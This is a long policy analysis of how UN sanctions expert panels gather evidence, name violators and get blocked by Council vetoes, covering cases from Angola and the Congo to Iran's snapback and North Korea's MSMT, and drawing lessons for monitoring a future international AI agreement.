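| Corroborating findings with credible sources | A Council working group's 2006 recommendations | No |
| Using two independent sources | Reported advice from UN lawyers | No |
| Offering a right of reply | The 2006 recommendations, and occasionally a resolution | Only if a resolution requires it |
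| Agreement among the experts | Each panel's own practice | No common rule |
| Committee discussion and publication | Resolutions, committee guidelines and custom | Varies by committee |

### The 2006 best practices

S/2006/997, a report by the Security Council's working group on general sanctions issues, is the closest thing to a common rulebook. The Council set up the group in 2000 under pressure from elected members. The group then failed to reach consensus for more than five years, largely because of various permanent members' positions, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007).

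In S/2006/997, the group recommended that panels explain their methods, identify their sources as far as possible and corroborate their findings. It also recommended a right of reply (the chance to answer a finding before publication) for anyone a panel names as a violator. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the UN Security Council took note of the practices "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same, but it did not make any of them obligatory.

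Most panels now describe their methods in their reports, but this does not guarantee that they follow them. In PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions*, Enrico Carisch, a former UN sanctions investigator, gives the Yemen panel as an example. The panel wrote that it had no evidence yet of who had supplied the missiles that Houthi forces fired at Saudi Arabia. In the next paragraph, it declared that Iran had breached the sanctions by failing to prevent the supply. Carisch says nobody had used the clause on preventing supply to accuse a state of negligence in twenty years. Eleven Security Council members backed a British draft resolution that repeated the charge, but Russia vetoed it.

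The Yemen panel had good reason to suspect Iran, because it had concluded that the missile debris was of Iranian origin. But failing to prevent a shipment is a different offence from sending one, and few readers of the headlines would have noticed which one the panel meant.

The Angola panel had set itself a stricter rule in 2000 (Ricart 2008, *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work*). It would name a political leader only if it had direct evidence, confirmed by at least two other credible sources. The experts admitted that this let some important sanctions breakers go unnamed. Their evidence still had weaknesses, because they relied heavily on videotaped interviews with rebel defectors and nobody fully transcribed the more than fifteen hours of tape. Alex Vines, a former member of the Liberia panel, says they also left out Zambia for fear that Angola would use the report as a pretext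 to invade Zambia. The omission made the report look biased against French-speaking countries.

The Angola panel's successor promised to put its allegations to the people concerned, but Ricart found no replies from the air transport companies and individuals it accused in its report.

### The Congo lists

In October 2002, a UN panel accused many companies and officials of profiting from the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The panel had no sanctions to monitor. The Security Council had asked it to find out how minerals and other resources were financing the war. It responded by proposing financial sanctions on 54 people and 29 companies, according to UN Wire's *Senior African Officials, Multinationals Implicated In Exploitation* (2002).

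The experts also listed 85 companies they considered in breach of the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, a voluntary code of business ethics. The list included Anglo American, Barclays, Bayer and De Beers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *U.N. panel calls for sanctions on companies that plundered country's wealth* (2002). Some companies had only remote links to the Congo, such as buying processed metal that might have come from there.

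The UN Panel of Experts said in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2002) that it had relied on well-substantiated information, mostly documents, from several independent sources. But Ricart notes that the panel seldom attached the documents, so the companies could not check this claim.

A year later, the same UN Panel of Experts described its standard more modestly in *Letter dated 23 October 2003 from the Secretary-General* (2003). It said it had looked for "reasonableness" or "sufficient cause", meaning enough information to show that a company had a case to answer. That is a sensible test for opening an investigation, but it is weaker than the balance of probabilities and a poor basis for asking the Council to freeze someone's money.

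Soon after the report was published, governments attacked it in a Council debate, which the United Nations summarised in *Neighbouring Countries, Denying Allegations by Expert Panel, Call for More Evidence*. Many of them were defending themselves or their companies. Oman's representative called the claims against Oryx Natural Resources, a mining company with an Omani chairman, false and malicious. The panel had said that Oryx represented hidden Zimbabwean military interests. South Africa complained that the panel had asked for a list of every South African company operating in the Congo without saying which ones it suspected. Belgium generally supported the panel but regretted that it had not respected the companies' right to be heard.

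After threats of litigation, the Council told the panel in January 2003 to talk to those it had named, show them its evidence on request and collect their reactions for publication. UN lawyers advised the panel that it could release documents unless doing so would endanger someone, break a confidence or compromise its internal decision-making. The panel then met companies in Nairobi and Paris.

The panel counted 157 parties in all, presumably because some appeared on more than one list. It heard from 119 of them, and the other 38 never responded. Of the 119 cases, it classed 61 as resolved and eight as provisionally resolved. The remaining 50 went to governments or to the national offices that handle complaints under the OECD code.

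The panel's "resolved" category covered very different outcomes. Some mineral buyers admitted that they had not properly checked where their supplies came from, and promised to improve. Several diamond importers stopped dealing with Congolese companies that could not meet ethical standards. Other firms had worked in the country since before the war and looked suspicious because rebels had taken over the area. The panel concluded that these firms had behaved responsibly and had not directly funded the conflict. If it had heard from them before publication, it might not have listed them.

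The panel would not say that it had been wrong about anyone, and insisted that resolving a case did not invalidate its earlier findings. Readers of the final list therefore could not tell which companies had changed their conduct and which had been innocent. When Corporate Watch, a British campaign group, asked the businessman John Bredenkamp's companies about their provisional settlement, they said that all matters of substance were resolved and complained of the panel's "misconceived allegations". The group could find out little about what the companies had promised. *Unanswered questions* (2004), a study by the human rights organisation RAID, examined what the process had left unsettled.

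The panel's broader account has held up better than its list of names. Human Rights Watch (2003) said a growing number of independent reports supported the panel's central findings. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for looting by its soldiers in the Congo, and Ricart treats the judgment as an endorsement of the panel's findings. But the case was between two states, and the court did not test the allegations against companies. Strong evidence that minerals paid for a war does little to show whether a particular bank or metal processor did anything wrong.

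### Project Opus

The Libya panel made a much more detailed case in 2021, concluding that a private military operation called Project Opus had tried to help Khalifa Haftar, the commander whose forces attacked Tripoli in 2019. The New York Times obtained the confidential report that February and described an $80 million plan to supply aircraft, boats and cyber specialists. Jordan blocked a sale of attack helicopters, so the organisers bought other helicopters in South Africa. About twenty operatives went to Benghazi in June 2019 but left for Malta within days in two boats.

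The panel accused Erik Prince, the American founder of the security company Blackwater, of proposing the operation to Haftar and helping to evade the arms embargo. Prince denied this, telling the New York Times that he had never met Haftar and had nothing to do with sending aircraft, weapons or people to Libya. Christiaan Durrant, an Australian former pilot whose company the panel linked to the operation, also denied breaking sanctions.

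These allegations needed different kinds of evidence. Investigators can trace aircraft through sale documents and flight records, but a claim about what two men discussed in private depends much more on who described the meeting. An outside reader can accept that the helicopters reached Libya without being able to judge who first suggested sending them.

Prince had to answer the accusation in a newspaper before the UN published the report. UN panels also lack a regular procedure for correcting their findings. According to Kapoor, a panel may drop an investigation for lack of evidence without clearing the person it named. States have asked for a way to correct or update reports after publication.

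### The Kargu-2 passage

The Libya panel's 2021 report became better known for a short passage about drones in the 2020 fighting, when forces loyal to the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back Haftar's troops. The experts wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that flies into its target and explodes. They said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

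The report's photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage were good evidence that somebody had brought the weapon into Libya. They were enough to support a finding about the arms embargo, which did not depend on how the drone chose its targets. Newspapers and magazines around the world soon reported that a drone might have attacked people on its own for the first time, but the experts had not quite said so. They published no evidence that a Kargu-2 had selected a human target by itself, and they did not say explicitly that one had killed anybody.

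Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, thought an autonomous attack was quite possible but unproven. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations was unsure why the passage had attracted so much attention, because armies had used similar munitions with some autonomy for years. The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying so, and it had advertised both autonomous and manual operation.

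The experts could have avoided most of this confusion by writing that the drone could attack without an operator's control and that they did not know whether it had done so. Investigators would probably need the drone's internal records or an honest account from its operator to learn which mode it was in.

### Named but not sanctioned

A company on a UN sanctions list can ask the committee to remove it. A company named only in a panel's report has no such recourse, according to the *Compendium* of a 2015 review of UN sanctions sponsored by Australia and four European countries. Its name may still appear in the commercial databases that banks use to screen customers. Even a bank that does not believe the panel may decide that a small customer is not worth the risk.

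When the Congo panel told banks about accounts belonging to people or firms implicated in illegal activity, some of the banks closed the accounts, thanked the panel and promised to check new customers more carefully.

Panel reports have also helped prosecutors. In December 2000, a UN panel named Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch timber trader working in Liberia, and its report contributed to a Dutch investigation. Dutch courts then disagreed over whether the evidence proved a crime. One convicted him in 2006 of breaking an arms embargo, an appeal court acquitted him in 2008, and another convicted him in 2017 after a retrial.

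Experts have good reasons not to want a right of reply in every case. Insurgent groups can be hard to reach, and other parties refuse to cooperate. If a panel could not publish without an answer, a company could delay the report by not writing back. Advance warning could also help a suspect hide money or disrupt a police investigation. According to the *Compendium*, some experts told the 2015 review that standard rules would make panels less flexible and could threaten their independence, although others wanted clear, public standards of evidence.

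A deadline would solve the problem of delay, because the panel could publish once it passed. Early warning is a harder problem. The review proposed that panels give suspects' names to the committee in confidence and leave them out of published reports. This would protect innocent firms, but it would also let a committee member quietly shield one of its own companies, and it would deprive the panel of what is often its only means of pressure.

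### Governments that want a report changed

Governments have more ways than companies to influence a report. In 2018, the North Korea panel revised a report after Russia objected to its contents. The United States accused the panel of giving in to Russian pressure and blocked the revised version.

Permanent members also delay reports that embarrass them or their partners. In 2016 Russia held back a report linking a Darfur militia leader to profits from gold, and the UN did not issue it until September. Rwanda had no seat on the Council in mid-2012 and could not stop the Congo experts from publishing their allegations against it. If such pressure works even occasionally, published reports will tend to be harsher on countries without influence on the Council.

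A panel might protect its text by recording every change it makes after governments see a draft, and the evidence for each change. A government could still correct a mistake but would find it harder to quietly remove an accurate finding.

### Naming a chip seller or an AI laboratory

Monitors of an AI agreement would find chip sales easier to prove than training, because the accused company would control the best records of a training run. The 2021 report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya left unclear whether Kargu-2 drones had attacked people autonomously. To avoid similar ambiguity, monitors would need to state separately whether a company had the chips, whether it used them for training and whether the training run crossed the compute threshold. They should also give their confidence in each claim.

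The choice of standard could decide whether a laboratory is named. Suppose that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and that monitors' estimates are within a factor of two of the truth nine times out of ten. If the errors are symmetrical and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a laboratory estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has about an 83 per cent chance of being over the threshold, which easily meets the balance of probabilities. To be 95 per cent sure, the monitors would need an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

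Monitors could use a lower standard of proof for confidential inquiries than for publication. If they were 83 per cent confident of a violation, they would ask the laboratory for its records and tell its government. They would publish its name only if they were about 95 per cent confident, or if it refused to produce records it was required to keep. If it refused, they should report the refusal as the breach and say that the size of the training run was still unproven.

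A laboratory might be able to disprove the estimate only by revealing trade secrets, such as its model's size or training method. The agreement could let two or three reviewers with no ties to a competitor examine those records at the laboratory. They would publish their conclusion and any corrected figure, but not the details. Few outsiders could check such a calculation, so the monitors should ask specialists who did not work on the original to repeat it.

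Naming a listed company would also move its share price. If a chip company was worth $4 trillion, a fall of 1 per cent would cost its shareholders $40 billion. A leaked draft would therefore be valuable to traders. The agreement should forbid anyone who has seen a draft from trading in the company's shares, and require reports to be published while the markets are closed. Corrections would have to be published within days, because a correction in the next annual report would be of little use to shareholders who had already sold.

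Companies should normally have a short, fixed period to reply, perhaps ten working days, and the monitors should publish the reply with their finding. If a warning might lead a seller to move its chips, the monitors should inspect the chips before asking for a reply. They should also report any evidence in the company's favour, as Carisch recommends for UN panels.

Reports would need to distinguish companies that knowingly broke the rules from those whose products others diverted. Otherwise a leading chip designer could appear in nearly every smuggling case, much as well-known companies appeared on the Congo list because of distant links to the trade. A wrongly named firm would also need an independent reviewer who could order a correction, since the monitors would probably be immune from lawsuits.

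## Iran: from expert panel to disputed sanctions

Rules about evidence and replies only matter while there is a panel to follow them. The Security Council had a panel for Iran for just over five years, then ended it as part of a nuclear deal. The panel's mandate came back into force in 2025, but its experts did not return.

### The panel under resolution 1929

The Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, through Resolution 1737, because Iran would not stop enriching uranium. The resolution also set up the 1737 Committee to run the sanctions. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 widened them and gave the committee a panel of up to eight experts. Each permanent member of the Council had a national on the panel, as with North Korea, and the other three seats first went to experts from Germany, Japan and Nigeria.

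When a state seized Iranian cargo, the experts asked to inspect it. In October 2010 Nigerian officials opened 13 containers in Lagos that the shipping papers described as building materials, and found rockets and mortar shells. Iran said that a private company had been selling them to another West African country. This was no defence, because the UN embargo banned all Iranian arms exports. In 2014 the experts examined rockets that the Israeli navy had seized from behind bags of Iranian cement on the Klos C, a cargo ship in the Red Sea. They concluded that the rockets came from Iran.

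Purchases for the nuclear programme were harder to prove, because few of the goods were obviously nuclear. One of the clearest cases involved valves for a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak. The buyer was already on the UN sanctions list, so its agents ordered through front companies in Turkey and Azerbaijan. In 2010 and 2011 they obtained about 90 German valves and more than 850 Indian ones. A court in Hamburg convicted four men in 2013. The panel reported on the case, but only German investigators could search offices and read the suspects' emails.

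The experts also looked at seized carbon fibre, which Iran wanted for the rotors of its newer centrifuges but which is also used in aircraft and bicycles. The UN's lists covered only the stronger grades, so somebody had to establish a fibre's strength before the panel could say whether it was listed.

By the time of its last report, in June 2015, the panel was hearing of hardly any new purchases. It suggested that Iran might have been buying less, or that governments might have stopped reporting cases to avoid upsetting the nuclear talks. As recently as April, Britain had told the panel about an active Iranian purchasing network. A panel that depends on governments for its leads has no good way to tell which explanation is right.

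### What resolution 2231 put in its place

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in resolution 2231. The old sanctions stopped applying in January 2016, and the committee and its panel ended with them.

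Some restrictions on arms, missiles and nuclear-related goods remained, but the Council did not appoint anyone to investigate breaches. One of its members acted as facilitator, passing on letters and arranging informal meetings. The UN Secretariat reported every six months on how states were applying the resolution. The Council held two briefings a year, down from four under the old committee, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

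The deal also created a procurement channel, through which Iran could legally buy listed nuclear and dual-use goods. If a European firm wanted to sell a high-grade pressure gauge to an Iranian refinery, for example, its government sent the Council a proposal naming the item and the end user, with a signed statement from Iran about the intended use. The proposal went to a working group of the deal's parties, including Iran. If no member objected within 20 working days, the group recommended approval. If one did, any two members could refer the case to the Joint Commission, the deal's governing body. The Commission had 10 working days to decide by consensus.

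An approval took effect unless the Council passed a resolution against it within five working days. An uncontested sale could go through in about five weeks. The exporting government also had to secure the right to check where the goods went and how Iran used them.

States rarely used the channel, submitting only about fifty proposals by the early 2020s, of which more than half were approved. In 2002, the Iraq committee had received about fifty requests from outside Oil-for-Food every day or two. One reason for the low use was that the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, so an exporter with UN approval could still lose its American business. Iran could also keep buying through front companies, and the UN no longer had a panel to look for sales that bypassed the channel.

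### The argument over missile and drone wreckage

The Secretariat's staff took on some of the panel's old work. From 2017 they went to Saudi Arabia to examine debris from missiles and drones that had hit the country. In December 2019 the Secretary-General reported that the UN could not yet confirm that the weapons used in that year's attack on Saudi oil plants were Iranian. Six months later he reported that the cruise missiles used in the attack, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin.

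Russia said the Secretariat had no right to carry out such inspections. The Council had set out the Secretariat's tasks in a January 2016 note, and they did not include investigating. Western governments replied that officials who had to report on compliance must be able to look at evidence, or they could only repeat what governments told them.

Russia had a reasonable point, because Iran had negotiated an end to the panel and could fairly complain if the same inspections resumed under another name. But the resolution did not forbid UN officials from accepting an invitation from the country where the wreckage lay.

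The dispute became much sharper in October 2022, when Ukraine invited the UN to examine the drones Russia was using against its cities. Russia's deputy ambassador said Moscow would have to reassess its cooperation with the UN if the Secretary-General sent inspectors. The Secretariat's report that December reached no conclusion about the drones. An AI agreement could avoid this kind of argument by specifying who may examine a seized chip, and at whose invitation.

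### How snapback reverses the veto

In 2015 Western negotiators expected that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China might veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 dealt with this by making the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on imposing them. The procedure has three steps:

1. A state that is party to the deal tells the Council that it believes there has been "significant non-performance" of the commitments in it.
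2. A Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so after ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, the earlier sanctions return automatically.

The resolution in the second step needs nine votes and no veto, like any other. One permanent member can ordinarily block sanctions that the other fourteen members want, but under snapback it can also bring sanctions back when the other fourteen want to keep them lifted. News reports such as CFJC Today's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline* described the process as veto-proof, although it gives the veto to permanent members that want sanctions restored instead of those that oppose them.

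The power to trigger snapback was due to expire with resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it by notifying the Council on 28 August. If they had waited about three more weeks, the 30-day countdown would have run past the expiry date, so they were under pressure to act while talks were still going on.

South Korea, then the Council's president, introduced the required draft on 8 September but did not immediately schedule a vote because negotiations were continuing, according to Security Council Report (2025). On 19 September the draft got four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according to Dawn's *Bid to lift UNSC nuclear sanctions on Iran fails to pass* (2025). A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have postponed the sanctions until 18 April 2026. The same four countries voted for it, according to the United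 Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight Greenwich Mean Time. This is probably why Britain gives the date as 28 September.

Neither draft came close to the nine votes needed to pass, so Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes. It still mattered that the Council was voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, because Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution to reimpose them.

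### The case for the snapback

The three European governments rely mainly on the text of resolution 2231. It requires a notification from a party that "believes" there has been significant non-performance, but does not require a court or the Council to agree. Britain told the Council in June 2026 that the three had followed the procedure in full and that six earlier resolutions were back in force, according to a United Nations transcript.

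They also had strong evidence that Iran was not meeting its commitments. The deal limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, and Iran had accumulated more than 400 kg enriched to 60 per cent. Britain's ambassador said that no other country without nuclear weapons enriches to that level (Newsroom America, *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). France says it never broke its own commitments. The Europeans had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, and in the summer of 2025 they offered to delay snapback if Iran returned to talks and let inspectors back in.

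### The case against it

Russia, China and Iran argue that a state that breaks an agreement cannot then use that agreement's remedies. The International Court of Justice stated a similar principle in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. The United States left the deal in 2018 while inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied with it. Iran says the Europeans then failed to deliver the trade it was promised, and in October 2023 they kept sanctions they were due to lift under the deal. According to the United Nations summary of the March 2026 debate, Russia said that these countries had lost the right to invoke snapback because of such "chronic violations".

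On this view, Iran's extra enrichment was a response to the other side's breach. The deal records Iran's warning that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which makes it harder to blame Iran alone for the collapse of inspections.

According to Telangana Today, critics also say that the Europeans bypassed the 35-day period the deal gives its parties to settle a dispute before anyone goes to the Council. If the notification was invalid for any of these reasons, resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. The Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme would then be over, and there would be no committee for a panel to assist.

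The Europeans seem to have the better case on the wording, since the resolution makes the trigger depend on what the notifying state believes. The dispute procedure is their weakest point, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a process started in 2020 still counted five years later.

No court has ruled on the dispute, and in practice the outcome depended on whose position others accepted. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected its claim to be a party, and the Secretary-General did nothing to restore the sanctions. In 2025 most members accepted the European notification. France told the Council that the Secretary-General had acknowledged the return of the sanctions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious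 session* (2026).

### A committee that could only approve exemptions

The restored committee had no chair and never met in its first year, but it handled some business in writing. By early June it had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and allowed all of them, according to Security Council Report. China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee, but this apparently did not count as an objection.

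Opposition from China and Russia stopped the committee's other work. The committee did not approve an American update to the sanctions list or the eight experts the Secretariat had proposed in April. Diplomats told The National that the two countries had rejected all eight. China and Russia also blocked the committee's report on its own activities in March and again in June, so the Council met both times without a report to discuss.

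This position was somewhat inconsistent, because a state that denies a committee exists should have no say in its decisions. The other members could have treated China and Russia as absent. They don't appear to have tried, perhaps because an expert appointed over the two countries' objections would have had trouble getting answers from either.

The Council itself could still meet on Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The table shows how much the outcome depended on the question put to the vote.

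| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Postpone their return to April 2026 | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, and the sanctions returned |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee's work | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold another such meeting | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
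| 17 September 2026 | Extend the panel for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 27 October 2026 | Hold a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |

China and Russia voted against each time in 2026, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The eleven votes in favor were enough to hold a meeting but not to preserve the panel.

### The veto of 17 September 2026

The committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* noted, but the panel does. Resolution 1929 created the panel for an initial period of one year, and after snapback its mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. The United States proposed extending it for another year. By then the panel had been without members for almost all of its restored mandate, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on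 Iran*.

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that the draft had no legal basis and that he had warned its sponsors against putting it to a vote. His objection followed from Russia's view of snapback, under which the sanctions committee does not exist and so does not need a panel. His Chinese counterpart, Fu Cong, called American attacks on Iran the root of the crisis and said sanctions would worsen tensions, according to Mehr News, an Iranian agency.

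The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, gave a more political explanation, saying the experts would have exposed banned military cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed Shahed drones for its war in Ukraine. Russia may sincerely hold its legal view, but it also had an obvious interest in keeping investigators away from its arms trade with Iran.

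The UN General Assembly has debated every veto since 2022, including this one on 1 October. US ambassador Mike Waltz told the Assembly that Iran had exported arms to Russia, African countries and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and that the United States had information that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. He called these "precisely the activities independent experts should investigate", according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Without a panel, other states have to judge such claims by how much they trust the United States.

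Waltz said that the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not say how it would work. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported the plan the same day. The new body appears not to have started work by early December. In November the G7 countries repeated that they would apply the restored sanctions, according to Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries call on Iran to resume cooperation with IAEA*.

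### Protecting the monitors as well as the penalty

Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at a Washington think tank that favours tough sanctions, told RFE/RL (2025) just before the sanctions returned that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. By that test, snapback failed. Resolution 2231 protected the sanctions from a veto and revived the panel's mandate, but the panel still needed all fifteen Council members to accept its experts, and a year later it needed a vote that any permanent member could veto.

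An AI agreement with an automatic penalty, such as a cut-off of AI chips, would have the same weakness if its monitors needed regular renewal. Suppose that each yearly renewal had a 95 per cent chance of passing. The chance of ten in a row would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so the monitors would have a 40 per cent chance of disappearing at some point in the first decade. It would be safer for their mandate to continue until a large majority of the parties voted to end it. The parties could also approve a long list of experts at the start and fill each vacancy from it automatically. Above all, they should not disband the monitors when a country is behaving well. Nearly ten years passed between the end of the first Iran panel and snapback, so even a quick appointment would have brought in people who had to start again.

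An AI agreement would need to establish who decides whether a trigger is valid. Three arbitrators, named in advance, could rule within ten days on whether the accusing state was still a party and had followed the procedure. The agreement should also specify whether a state that has itself broken the agreement may still accuse others, since negotiators left this open in the 2015 Iran deal and the Security Council is still arguing about it.

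Snapback's 30-day countdown would also be too slow, because the hypothetical cluster of ten thousand chips could finish one of its 29-day runs before the countdown ended. Chip deliveries could instead stop on the day of the notification and resume if the arbitrators rejected it. But a rival could then do damage just by making an accusation, as it could if deliveries stopped during a hold.

Allowing the penalty only after the monitors have found a breach would guard against false accusations, but a country could then escape the penalty by blocking the monitors' appointment or refusing them visas. The agreement would therefore need to let the other parties trigger the penalty without a finding if one party had kept the monitors from working for, say, 30 days.

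## North Korea monitoring outside the United Nations

On 28 March 2024, two and a half years before the Iran veto, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's North Korea panel. The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force and the sanctions committee remained in place.

The panel had published 20 reports since 2010 and had begun to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia. In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue its work outside the UN.

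### Eleven governments instead of eight experts

The team's eleven members are the G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. All are American allies except New Zealand, which is a close partner. An official said at the launch in Seoul that other willing states could join (서, 2024, *New multinational body launched to monitor North Korea sanctions*), but the membership was the same two years later.

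South Korea proposed the team and led its early work, including the first report, according to Asia Business Daily's *11 Countries Including South Korea, US, and Japan*. Officials from the eleven governments sit on a steering committee, which first met in Washington in February 2025. They have said little publicly about the team's staff, its budget or how it approves a report. All eleven governments issue each report jointly, so any of them can presumably object to a passage. If so, the team has a consensus rule of its own, but its member governments mostly agree about North Korea.

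The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) has no UN mandate. The Security Council had urged all states to cooperate with the UN panel of experts, but it has not asked them to cooperate with the MSMT. The team's officials also lack the UN experts' immunity, although a company would probably find it hard to sue the eleven governments that take part.

The members acknowledged some of these limits when they sent their first report to the Council. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 29 May 2025* (2025), they wrote that the team "does not replace the Panel" and asked the North Korea committee to consider the findings. China and Russia sit on that committee, so it cannot act on the findings without their agreement.

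### Three reports in two years

The panel reported twice a year on the whole range of sanctions. The MSMT published its first report 13 months after the panel closed, and each of its reports has covered one subject. The table compares the MSMT's reports with the panel's last report.

| Report | Subject | Main sources | Evidence shown | Notice to those accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, March 2024 | All the sanctions | The experts' inquiries, governments, public records | Documents, photographs and some replies | Letters asking for an answer |
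| MSMT, May 2025 | Military cooperation with Russia | Member governments, international organisations, research groups | Satellite images, ship and aircraft numbers | None described |
| MSMT, October 2025 | Cyber theft and IT workers | Member governments, security companies, public records | Names, bank accounts, cryptocurrency addresses | China already had most of the information about it |
| MSMT, September 2026 | Workers abroad | Member governments, public records | Estimates by country, names of organisations that send workers | Advance notice to 35 countries |

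In its May 2025 report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team continued the panel's inquiry into arms shipments. It named four Russian ships, all already reported on by the panel, that had carried containers from North Korea. It also gave the tail numbers of six aircraft that had carried missiles or related cargo, so outsiders could look for them in flight records and satellite images.

The totals are harder to check. Of the 42 numbered paragraphs in the main text, 19 cite "an MSMT participating state" without naming it. One of these states said Russian ships had delivered as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition between January and mid-December 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over the 20 months from August 2023 to March 2025. The state's figure is about three times as high per month, though the two counts covered different kinds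 of ammunition. To its credit, the team printed both figures, but it did not explain the difference.

The UN panel also relied on information from unnamed governments, but its Chinese and Russian experts could question it. Members of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) have less reason to challenge one another's intelligence.

For the October 2025 report, the team got evidence from outside the member governments by drawing on six private companies, including Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Banks and exchanges could compare the accounts and addresses published in the report with their own records. 38 North praised the case studies but found that the explanation of how IT workers' pay moved was too scattered.

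The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's October report also covered people in two of its member states, Japan and the United States, who had helped North Korean IT workers. But the team said it would not assess companies' compliance or blame particular services. One of the six contributors was Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work where North Korean IT workers might well look for jobs. Companies may share more if they know the report will not criticise them, but readers then learn less about what those companies did wrong.

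### How many workers?

MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries. Nearly all were in China and Russia, and some were making military drones in Russian factories. The UN panel's last report estimated more than 100,000 in about 40 countries. MSMT's wide range conveys the uncertainty better, but The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) left out the range and reported "around 100,000".

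The team also estimated that the workers earned North Korea between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. It put average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year and said that pay in China was generally lower. Even if every worker earned the Russian average, the lowest estimate of their number would give

35,600 × $7,500 ≈ $267 million,

which is far below $450 million. IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may account for some of the gap. The highest estimate of their number gives about $760 million, much closer to the top of the range.

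The team expressed high confidence in its findings partly because the material agreed with its existing understanding of the labour programme. This agreement is a weak test, because the eleven governments share intelligence and may all be making the same mistake.

The team gave the countries concerned more chance to respond than it appears to have done in May 2025. It told 35 countries about its findings in advance and promised to include any reply that gave substantial new information or described action against the workers. It would presumably not print a simple denial. The team also offered to publicise investigations and repatriations in later reports, which rewards governments that cooperate.

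### The case for leaving the UN

Eric Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, argued soon after the veto in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* that monitoring would work better outside the UN. He wrote that the sanctions committee had not acted on any panel recommendation about enforcement since 2017. Chinese and Russian experts on the panel could keep an investigation out of the report because all the experts had to agree on the text. Governments then shared less intelligence because the panel could not publish the best of it.

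Penton-Voak had a grievance from losing his post, but other former members had described similar obstruction.

He wanted a new body to hire skilled investigators of any nationality, who would step aside from cases involving their own countries. They would need better databases, and lawyers to deal with companies that threatened to sue. They could publish findings as cases arose instead of waiting for the next regular report. He would have kept the right of reply, although he said that neither sanctions evaders nor the states helping them had answered constructively during his two years in charge.

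The MSMT is free of the Chinese and Russian veto, but governments still control its reports, whereas Penton-Voak proposed independent investigators. The MSMT has also published less often than the panel did.

In September 2026, the team's members urged the Security Council to restore the UN panel of experts with the same strength and structure as before, according to the British foreign ministry's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. That would presumably mean readmitting Chinese and Russian experts. The members may think UN authority is worth the obstruction, but they also know Russia is unlikely to agree.

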